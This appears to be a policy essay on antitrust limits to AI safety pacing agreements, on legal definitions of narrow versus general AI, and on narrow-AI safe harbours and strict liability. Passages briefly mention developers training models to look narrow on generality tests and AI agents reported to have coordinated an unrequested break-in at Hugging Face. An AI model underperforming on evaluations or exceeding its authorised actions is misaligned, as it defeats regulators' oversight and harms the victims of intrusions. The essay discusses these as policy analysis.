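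One of the delays described in the government's complaint involved a device that fed gases leaking past the pistons back into the engine to be burned. The carmakers fitted it to cars sold in California from the 1961 models. They could allegedly have fitted it nationwide from the 1962 models, but agreed to wait until the 1963 models.

The carmakers also told California officials in 1964 that equipment to clean exhaust gases would not be ready before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent suppliers, which meant that it would require exhaust controls starting with the 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

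The carmakers settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so the government never had to prove its account at trial. The settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* prohibited them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls. It also required them to license the relevant patents to others without charge, and restricted when they could exchange confidential technical information or make joint statements to regulators.

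Farmers sued the carmakers over smog damage to their crops, but in 1973 a federal appeals court held that they could not recover damages under antitrust law because they were not part of the market in which competition had allegedly failed. If AI developers agreed to neglect safety, people harmed outside the market might face the same obstacle, though they could still rely on ordinary liability law.

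### The European diesel case

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million because it revealed the cartel.

Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about a system that sprays a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. The fluid helps convert nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, into harmless gases. Using more fluid cleans the exhaust more thoroughly but requires a larger fluid tank or more frequent refills.

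Suppose a car uses one litre of AdBlue every 1,000 kilometres, so its 16-litre AdBlue tank lasts 16,000 kilometres. If the manufacturer doubles the dose to clean the exhaust better, the tank lasts only 8,000 kilometres, and a rival can advertise a car that needs half as many refills. The carmakers agreed on tank sizes, the distance between refills and an estimate of average consumption, so each could be confident that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

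The Commission treated this as a restriction of competition by object, although the companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers. It reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for holding back technical development. AI developers would be unlikely to get the same discount now that this precedent exists.

The Commission told the carmakers that some of what their engineers had discussed was lawful. They could standardise the opening for refilling the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for AdBlue, and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose. Companies can apparently do a good deal of technical work together as long as they do not also agree on how well their products will perform.

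### Does a capability slowdown have the same structure?

A pacing agreement would hold back models that might endanger the public, unlike the car cases, in which companies held back equipment that protected it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the slowdown, but he drew a similar distinction when he argued that giving up on better cars is quite different from refusing to sell faster ones before they are safe.

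It helps to ask whether each participant may still do more for safety on its own. The carmakers effectively set a maximum. A carmaker that fitted the American device a year early would have broken the alleged agreement, and a German carmaker that cleaned its exhaust far better than its rivals would have defeated the purpose of the German agreement. The 60-day contract sets only a minimum for safety work, so A may still test for 90 days.

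A small amendment could change that. Suppose A and B also agreed to introduce a new safeguard only when both were ready. If A finished it in March and B in September, A's customers would go without it for six months. Alford warns that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose developers to a charge of quality manipulation, in which rivals agree not to improve their products. This kind of agreement is the most like the smog case, and a safe harbour should not cover it.

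Free sharing of safety methods can also weaken the incentive to compete on safety. Amodei says job candidates who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices often tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this competition a "race to the top". If every developer adopted the same methods on the same day, none could attract staff or customers by being safer. Sharing is probably still worthwhile for urgent faults, such as a prompt that defeats every model's safeguards, but the case for sharing long-term research is less clear.

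The comparison with cars is less favourable to pacing in another respect. Pollution-control equipment did almost nothing but good, so nobody had to ask whether the benefits of delaying it outweighed the harms. Faster AI development has benefits as well as dangers. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, so by his own account a long delay could lead to deaths. A slowdown would be justified only if the disasters it prevented outweighed the benefits it postponed.

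David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, presumably because a catastrophe would reduce output far more than the agreements would. This argument works if the danger is real and the agreement reduces it. But a court that accepted the argument at the start of a case would have to take both points on trust, and any cartel could claim that a disaster was coming.

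John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the developers chose their words badly. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, so the developers could have announced joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. He may be right about the litigation, but the carmakers also described their cooperation as technical. How the companies use the time is a better test than how they describe the agreement. A and B can explain the delay if they spend their 60 days on tests they would otherwise have skipped, but it looks like ordinary collusion if their safety staff do nothing different.

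### What a leading company gains from a freeze

A pause can be worth a great deal to the company that is ahead at the start. Suppose the company with the best model earns an extra $500 million a month, and training the next model costs $1 billion. Company A is ahead today, but without a pause, company B will overtake it in two months and stay ahead for the following four.

| Illustrative results over six months | Months with the best model | Extra revenue | Training cost | Net result |
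|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, no freeze** | 2 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| **A, six-month freeze** | 6 | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
| **B, no freeze** | 4 | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| **B, six-month freeze** | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The freeze is worth $3 billion to A and costs B $1 billion. A would want the freeze even if it cared nothing about safety. B would sign only if it valued the extra safety at more than $1 billion, or if A paid it to sign. If A paid B $2 billion, both would be better off, at their customers' expense. Enforcers examining a pause should therefore look for money passing between the participants, including money disguised as an investment or a generous supply contract.

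Karpf thinks Anthropic was ahead when Amodei wrote his essay. If so, the praise from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic merely wanted to freeze its lead, since companies that were behind would normally resist that. The evidence is weak because praising the essay did not commit them to anything, and none of them promised to hold back a product.

A freeze also helps companies that have not joined it. If developer C is eight months behind A and keeps working through a six-month freeze, it will be only two months behind at the end. A leading company with purely commercial motives would want the freeze to cover C, or would try to slow C down in other ways. Amodei asks for rules that bind every American frontier developer, and for tighter controls on chip exports and distillation to hold back Chinese ones. Each measure has a safety or security rationale,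 but together they would also protect Anthropic's lead.

Export controls may not make a pause stable either. The New Indian Express cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players race for a prize that may not exist and may lose control of what they build. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. If that is right, giving Chinese developers evidence about accidents would do more to sustain a pause than restricting their hardware.

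Anthropic's past conduct supports both readings of its motives. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reviews two lists of what the company has done. Amodei's list of costly choices includes delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological information aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The critic Nathan Calvin lists deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and dropping earlier commitments to slow down alone if Anthropic could not show that its models were safe enough. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei lists cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

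The best evidence of motive is what a leading company gives up when its rivals have promised nothing. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next main training run by at least six weeks is hard to explain as an attempt to freeze the market, because its competitors could keep training. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others will follow. But on its own, Anthropic will wait only 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, while it wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90.

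## Can the law tell narrow AI from general AI?

Dario Amodei wants strict rules for frontier models only, and a narrow-AI safe harbour would exempt systems of limited generality. Both ideas need a definition that a company can apply to its own model. Lawmakers can separate the clear cases by looking at what a model does. But most of their numerical thresholds measure the size of a model or its developer, which is a poor guide to how many kinds of work the model can do.

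Two models show the difficulty of telling narrow AI from general AI. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, can draft a contract, fix a computer program and explain a poem. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters that works only with DNA. Most people would call the language model general and Evo 2 narrow.

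### What the available tests measure

The most direct test is the range of tasks a model can perform, but there is no agreed way to count them. Evo 2 can predict whether a mutation is harmful, find genes in a raw DNA sequence and write new DNA, which a biologist might count as three tasks and a lawyer as one. A language model that writes contracts, programs and poems is broader on any reasonable count, because those tasks have almost nothing in common.

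Training compute is much easier to count. It is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, a developer uses to train a model. More compute usually makes a model of a given type more capable, but the amount of compute does not show what the developer trained the model to do.

A regulator could also give each model many tests from unrelated fields. This comes closer to measuring generality, but the regulator gets the results only after the developer has built the model. The last criterion is the developer's size, usually measured by revenue. Size indicates which developers can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure any property of the model.

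California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria that the state's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. Under these criteria, developers should be able to tell early, ideally before training starts, whether they are covered. The answer should be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to check it.

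Compute meets the first two criteria well because developers plan their training budgets in advance. It meets the third less well because the leading companies rarely publish their compute figures. A test battery has roughly the opposite strengths, because an outside laboratory can run it, but only once the model exists.

### The European Union's definitions

The EU's AI Act has a legal category for general AI, the "general-purpose AI model". *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the definition from Article 3(63). The model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however its provider puts it on the market. Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of systems or applications. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development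 or prototyping before release.

These words describe generality fairly well, but a company can't tell from them how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that, under Recital 98 of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without human labels.

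Under a literal reading of the recital, Evo 2 would be a general-purpose model. It has 40 times as many parameters as the recital requires, and it learned by predicting the next letter of DNA in a very large collection of genomes.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest the opposite. Under their rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 exceeds the compute threshold, as the arithmetic below shows, but it doesn't meet the output condition because it produces DNA sequences. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, shows that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP.

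The output test is also only a guide, because the range of tasks a model can perform takes precedence over its output and compute. A speech transcription model, for example, generates text and may use more than 10²³ FLOP, in which case it would pass both parts of the rule. But Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that systems built purely for transcription or weather forecasting fall outside the category, because a model must also be general in function.

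The Act has a stricter category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this category if suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

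A developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the number of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and its number of users. These criteria describe generality and influence much better than a compute figure, but they require a judgment about each model.

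Article 51 of the EU AI Act applies only to general-purpose models and uses training compute to identify the most powerful of them. A weather model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore not enter the systemic-risk category, though other parts of the Act might still cover a risky use of it.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the amendments delay the rules for high-risk uses but do not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. The consolidated text of 27 July still contains the 10²⁵ figure.

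The compute threshold may not last. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. An internal note from earlier in the year had listed a review of the threshold as a priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

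### The American state laws

Congress has not defined general AI for this purpose. Several bipartisan proposals for mandatory safety rules had not become law by late November 2026, as Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the three laws now use almost the same definitions.

California's came first, with SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, shows that its definition has three layers:

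1. **Foundation model.** The developer trained it "on a broad data set" and designed it "for generality of output", and the model is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".
2. **Frontier model.** This is a foundation model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations.
3. **Large frontier developer.** This is a company that has trained or begun training a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

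Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A "large developer" was one that had trained such a model and spent more than $100 million on compute in total. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a 2026 amendment replaced that spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

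The change matters for young companies. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion, spends $400 million on computing power to train a frontier model and has revenue of $50 million. New York's first version would have treated it as a large developer. The amended version gives the same company, with the same model, the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in SB 315, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Tam gives 2028 as the first year for those audits.

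| Legal category | Test of generality | Compute line | Test of developer size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU general-purpose model** | Significant generality and a wide range of distinct tasks | Above 10²³ FLOP, as a guide, with certain outputs | None |
| **EU model with systemic risk** | Must already be general-purpose | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | None |
| **Frontier model in California, New York and Illinois** | Broad data, general output and many distinctive tasks | Above 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |

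California's thresholds could change soon. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update them. The legislature would still have to act on the advice.

### Why compute cannot separate the two models

A common approximation for training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or one letter of DNA. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

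If the language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, its compute would be 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Brixi and colleagues trained the larger version of Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion tokens, so its compute is 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The general model would then have used less than three times as much compute as the narrow one.

The next table adds two more language models. The smaller has 8 billion parameters and was also trained on 15 trillion tokens. The larger is Meta's Llama 3 405B. Digital Magazin cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

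| Model | Training compute | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model, 8 billion parameters** | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| **Evo 2, 40 billion parameters** | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| **Language model, 70 billion parameters** | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| **Llama 3 405B** | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |

No single compute threshold can put all three language models on one side and Evo 2, the genome model, on the other. Every existing threshold puts Evo 2 and the 70-billion-parameter model on the same side. A lawmaker could set a new threshold between them, for example at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the smallest language model would then be classed as narrow, like Evo 2, although it can also discuss contracts and poems. A threshold low enough to cover that model would cover Evo 2 as well.

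In the EU, the wording of the law and the output test separate narrow AI from general AI. All three language models generate text and handle unrelated subjects, so they are general-purpose models, and Llama 3 405B is also presumed to pose systemic risk. Evo 2 probably falls outside both categories, despite Recital 98.

In the American states, the wording has hardly mattered so far, because all four models used too little compute to be covered. It would matter for a successor to Evo 2 trained with 45 times as much compute, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would argue that a model that writes only DNA lacks "generality of output". A regulator could reply that genomes from every branch of life are a broad data set, and that Brixi and colleagues call Evo 2 a "biological foundation model". The ordinary meaning of the words favours the developer, but the California statute doesn't say how different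 two outputs or tasks must be.

### Compute lines drift

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as the industry grows. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then the threshold would cover many models well behind the frontier.

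Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as one that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three years, a fifth of the American threshold. A fixed threshold could therefore catch more ordinary models while missing new ones as capable as those it was meant to cover. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect such changes, and California's annual review serves the same purpose.

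Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that models above a compute threshold should undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The threshold decides only which models are tested, so if a harmless model exceeds it, the developer loses some time and money. It is a more serious mistake if a dangerous model falls below the threshold and avoids testing.

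### Measuring generality directly

The best-known recent attempt to score generality is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the paper takes ten domains from it, each worth 10 points.

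| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

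Newer models would probably score higher, but the method matters more here than the totals. It easily identifies the genome model Evo 2 as narrow, because Evo 2 cannot read the questions and would score close to zero. Even GPT-4 earned points in six unrelated domains.

The total score is less suitable as a legal threshold because it combines how many kinds of task a model can do with how well it does them. GPT-4 could write essays, answer legal questions and program, yet a threshold of 50 points would have classed it as narrow. Lawmakers concerned with breadth could instead count the domains in which a model reaches a minimum score. With a minimum of 3 points, the count is five for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-5.

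In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems' performance on one scale and classed the systems separately as narrow or general. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only at the lowest level of performance. This approach is closer to what a narrow-AI safe harbour needs, though they left open exactly which tasks a test of generality should include.

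The main technical criticism of Hendrycks and colleagues, made by Fares Fourati in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), is that their arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, yet its total suggests a halfway competent generalist. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give it zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, warning that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia.

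The total also depends on how the domains are weighted. If storing long-term memories were worth 30 points, and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 44 (57 × 70/90), and the same model would no longer meet a legal threshold of 50. Psychologists also developed the theory by studying which abilities tend to go together in people. An AI system might master university mathematics but be unable to remember yesterday's conversation, a combination that is rare in people, so the human categories may not describe AI systems well.

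If the score had legal consequences, developers would also have a reason to make their models score badly. A developer could train its model to refuse questions outside one field so that it looked narrow during the test. Examiners would need enough access to retrain the model briefly and see whether the missing abilities return. Retraining makes the test slower and more intrusive, but it also helps with one of the hardest boundary cases.

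### A general model adapted to one task

Many products that look narrow contain a general model. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter language model, training it a little more on 100 million tokens of contracts. The extra training takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/150,000 of the original amount. The product only reviews contracts, but the model probably keeps most of its other abilities, and they might reappear if someone removed its instructions.

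California counts the compute for the original training run together with the compute for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer that used 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original run and another 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶.

A customer that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition depends on the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". Similarly, under a rule of thumb in the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the law firm, that threshold would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 50,000 times what it used.

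These rules sensibly leave the main duties with the company that built the general model, but they don't settle whether the contract reviewer is narrow. If a safe harbour depended only on the advertised purpose, a developer could describe a general model as a contract reviewer and avoid the stricter rules. The EU definition guards against this by applying "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

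### Narrow tools joined into an agent

Developers can also do the reverse and combine specialised parts into a system that does many things. Suppose a company links five models, each trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One searches scientific papers, one designs proteins, one writes laboratory instructions, one controls equipment and one plans the work. None reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, though their combined training compute is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

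The California statute defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs, so a court might treat an agent made of separate parts as one model. But the statute does not specify whether to add up the training compute of those parts. In the EU, a "general-purpose AI system" must be based on a general-purpose model, so a system made only of narrow models would fall outside that category however many jobs it could do.

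In practice, the part that plans an agent's work is usually a general language model, so the law can reach the agent's most flexible component. The gap would become more serious if developers learned to get the same flexibility from specialised models alone.

### More computation at the time of use

Training compute does not include the compute a model uses to answer a question. Generating one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A short answer of 500 tokens takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the model instead makes 100 attempts at a hard problem, uses 50,000 tokens for each and picks the best result, it needs 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much.

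A model given more computation at the time of use may produce a much better answer, especially in mathematics or programming, where it can check its own work. Its legal category stays the same, because nobody has trained it any further. The extra computation improves performance on tasks the model can already do more than it widens the range of tasks. Evo 2 could compare a million DNA sequences and still be unable to read a contract. Computation at the time of use is therefore a bigger problem for laws that use training compute to measure danger than for the distinction between narrow and general AI.

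### Distilled models

Distillation is a problem for both purposes. Suppose a developer trains a frontier model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a small model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes about 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the American threshold and just under the EU's guide figure of 10²³. Yet the small model may write, program and answer questions on hundreds of subjects.

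The EU can still treat the small model as general-purpose, because the Act's definition prevails over the guide figure. Under Recital 111, computation used to generate synthetic training data also counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for presuming systemic risk. If the large model uses 500 billion parameters for each token, producing 2 trillion tokens of answers takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (2 × 500 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹²). The small model would still be well below the threshold, so the Commission would have to designate it as a systemic risk based on its abilities.

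The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled one cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves distilled models out. The small model in the example might have fallen outside the first version too, because training it could cost far less than $5 million. California's legislature found more broadly in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

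## Should narrow AI have lighter rules than general AI?

Even with a perfect definition of narrow AI, whether it should have lighter rules would depend on the harm each rule is meant to prevent. A system that does one job is much less likely to escape human control than an agent that can do almost anything, so it makes sense to exempt it from rules meant to prevent that. But a narrow system can still misread a scan, reject a good job applicant or help someone design a toxin, and lighter rules on those harms would be hard to defend.

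### Aguirre's three properties

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the fullest case for a narrow-AI safe harbour. Aguirre worries most about systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. An autonomous system carries out long tasks with little human oversight. A general one handles many kinds of work, including kinds it was never trained for. An intelligent one, in his sense, matches human experts at whatever it does best. People combine all three properties, so a system with all three could replace them entirely, while a system that lacks one still needs people to supply it.

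AlphaFold, for example, is expert at predicting the shapes of proteins but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as general, but neither autonomous nor expert. His rules would become stricter with each property a system has:

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Nothing | Nothing |
| **One** | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, and may include a safety case |
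| **Two** | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| **All three** | An approved safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, with further safeguards such as a permanent off-switch |

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aguirre would also ban any model above a fixed limit on computing power until governments agreed to lift the limit.

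Under this scheme, a general system that cannot act on its own gets lighter rules for the same reason as an autonomous system that does a single job, so being narrow is just one way to qualify.

In March 2025, Aguirre knew of no system that was fully autonomous, general and expert, so his safe harbours would probably have covered nearly every product on sale. They would cover fewer now, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated a break-in that nobody had asked for and would probably have counted as all three.

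### Strict liability

Aguirre wants detailed regulation but expects it to take years, so he would change liability law first. Under ordinary fault-based liability, an injured person must prove that a company was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. If a company blows up an old building and cracks a neighbour's wall, the company pays for the wall even if it took every sensible precaution. The neighbour only has to prove that the explosion caused the crack. Aguirre's precedent is strict liability for transporting hazardous materials such as explosives, petrol and radioactive waste.

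He would apply strict liability to systems with all three properties. The liability would be "joint and several", so a victim could collect the full sum from any of the companies responsible, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and a judge could order a company to stop work that endangered the public.

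A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used less than a set amount of computing power. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's safety case, except under the computing limit, where credible estimates would be enough. A maker of narrow AI that escaped strict liability would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness, under the ordinary fault-based rule.

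Strict liability could change what a company builds. Suppose a developer can sell either a general agent or a narrow tool, and takes reasonable care with both. The expected harm from each is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do.

| Illustrative annual figures | General agent | Narrow tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit before damages** | $80 million | $60 million |
| **Expected harm despite reasonable care** | $30 million | $2 million |
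| **Profit under the fault-based rule** | $80 million | $60 million |
| **Profit under strict liability** | $50 million | $58 million |

In this example, the developer builds the agent under the fault-based rule, because a careful company does not pay for accidents that happen despite its care. Under strict liability, it builds the tool. A safe harbour would raise the tool's profit from $58 million to $60 million, but the developer would choose the tool without it. Most of the incentive to build the tool therefore comes from strict liability on the agent, and the safe harbour would mainly spare the developer of narrow AI some lawsuits and insurance costs.

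Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks to the public, and he would eventually let a company escape strict liability by complying with regulation. Dario Amodei would presumably object to this exemption, because he thinks compliance with AI laws should not protect companies from liability.

### Reasons to treat narrow systems more lightly

A developer can test a narrow system more thoroughly because it knows what the system is for. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen chest X-rays. Its developer can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar X-rays is below about 0.1%, because a classifier with a higher rate would have at most about a 5% chance of passing (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developer of an agent that does 500 kinds of work would need 1.5 million tests to be as confident about each kind, and customers could still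 ask the agent to do work that hadn't been tested.

This advantage shrinks when a narrow job has to be done in varied conditions. A hospital may buy a new scanner whose images differ from those used in testing. Aguirre notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but doing it safely requires a broad understanding of the world.

It is also usually easier to find out who was at fault when a narrow system fails. If a classifier misses a tumour, an investigator can compare the image, the classifier's output and the doctor's decision. An agent that has worked for three days may have used software from six companies and taken thousands of steps, any of which could have caused the failure. Aguirre cites this difficulty as a reason for strict liability, because victims can't prove fault if they can't trace it. The fault-based rule suits narrow systems better, although even their developers often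 can't explain why a neural network gave a particular answer.

Aguirre's third reason is that society could keep most of AI's benefits without building general agents. He points out that AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He thinks better tools for biologists and doctors would advance medicine without an artificial scientist to replace them. He admits that cures would take longer, but argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of general AI if society waited until it was safe.

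"Almost everyone" is too optimistic if the wait is long. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so hundreds of millions would die during a ten-year wait. We don't know how many of them general AI could have saved. Amodei, who hopes for rapid cures, would estimate the harm from waiting as much greater than Aguirre does. The answer depends on how much faster general systems would make discoveries than people with good narrow tools, and nobody has measured that.

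Finally, lighter rules give developers a reason to build narrower systems, but staying narrow may be difficult. Aguirre warns that making a system much stronger in one of the three properties tends to strengthen the others. He also expects that some of the best specialist systems would split their computing budget evenly between general training and one field. Such a system could be superhuman in its field and nearly human elsewhere, so it would not qualify as narrow. A strict safe harbour might therefore encourage developers to leave out the general knowledge that makes a specialist system reliable.

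### Dangerous narrow systems

Narrow systems can be dangerous, and biological design tools are the clearest example. Scientists use these models to predict how proteins, genes or whole genomes behave and to design new ones. Most of these models do nothing until a scientist gives them a task, but the knowledge that helps a scientist design a medicine could also help somebody design a toxin.

Recent assessments suggest that the danger is real but limited. The US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that existing tools could help design fairly simple things such as toxins, but could not design an entirely new virus. But progress has been quick. Later that year, King and colleagues used genome models to design working viruses that infect bacteria, as described in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. These viruses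 do not infect people, and the team needed considerable laboratory skill to make and test them.

Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. But his liability proposal makes no exception for such a system, so its developer could still claim the safe harbour by showing that it was narrow.

Suppose the narrow tool in the earlier example has an expected harm of $40 million instead of $2 million. With the safe harbour, a careful developer still earns $60 million from the tool, compared with $50 million from the agent, so it builds the tool. But after subtracting the harm, the tool is worth $20 million to society and the agent $50 million, so the safe harbour has encouraged the more harmful choice.

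One solution is to deny the safe harbour to any system with certain dangerous abilities, however narrow it is. Lawmakers should define those abilities fairly precisely, since a rule that excluded all biological models would burden thousands of harmless ones. Developers can also take precautions. Evo 2's developers, for example, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data.

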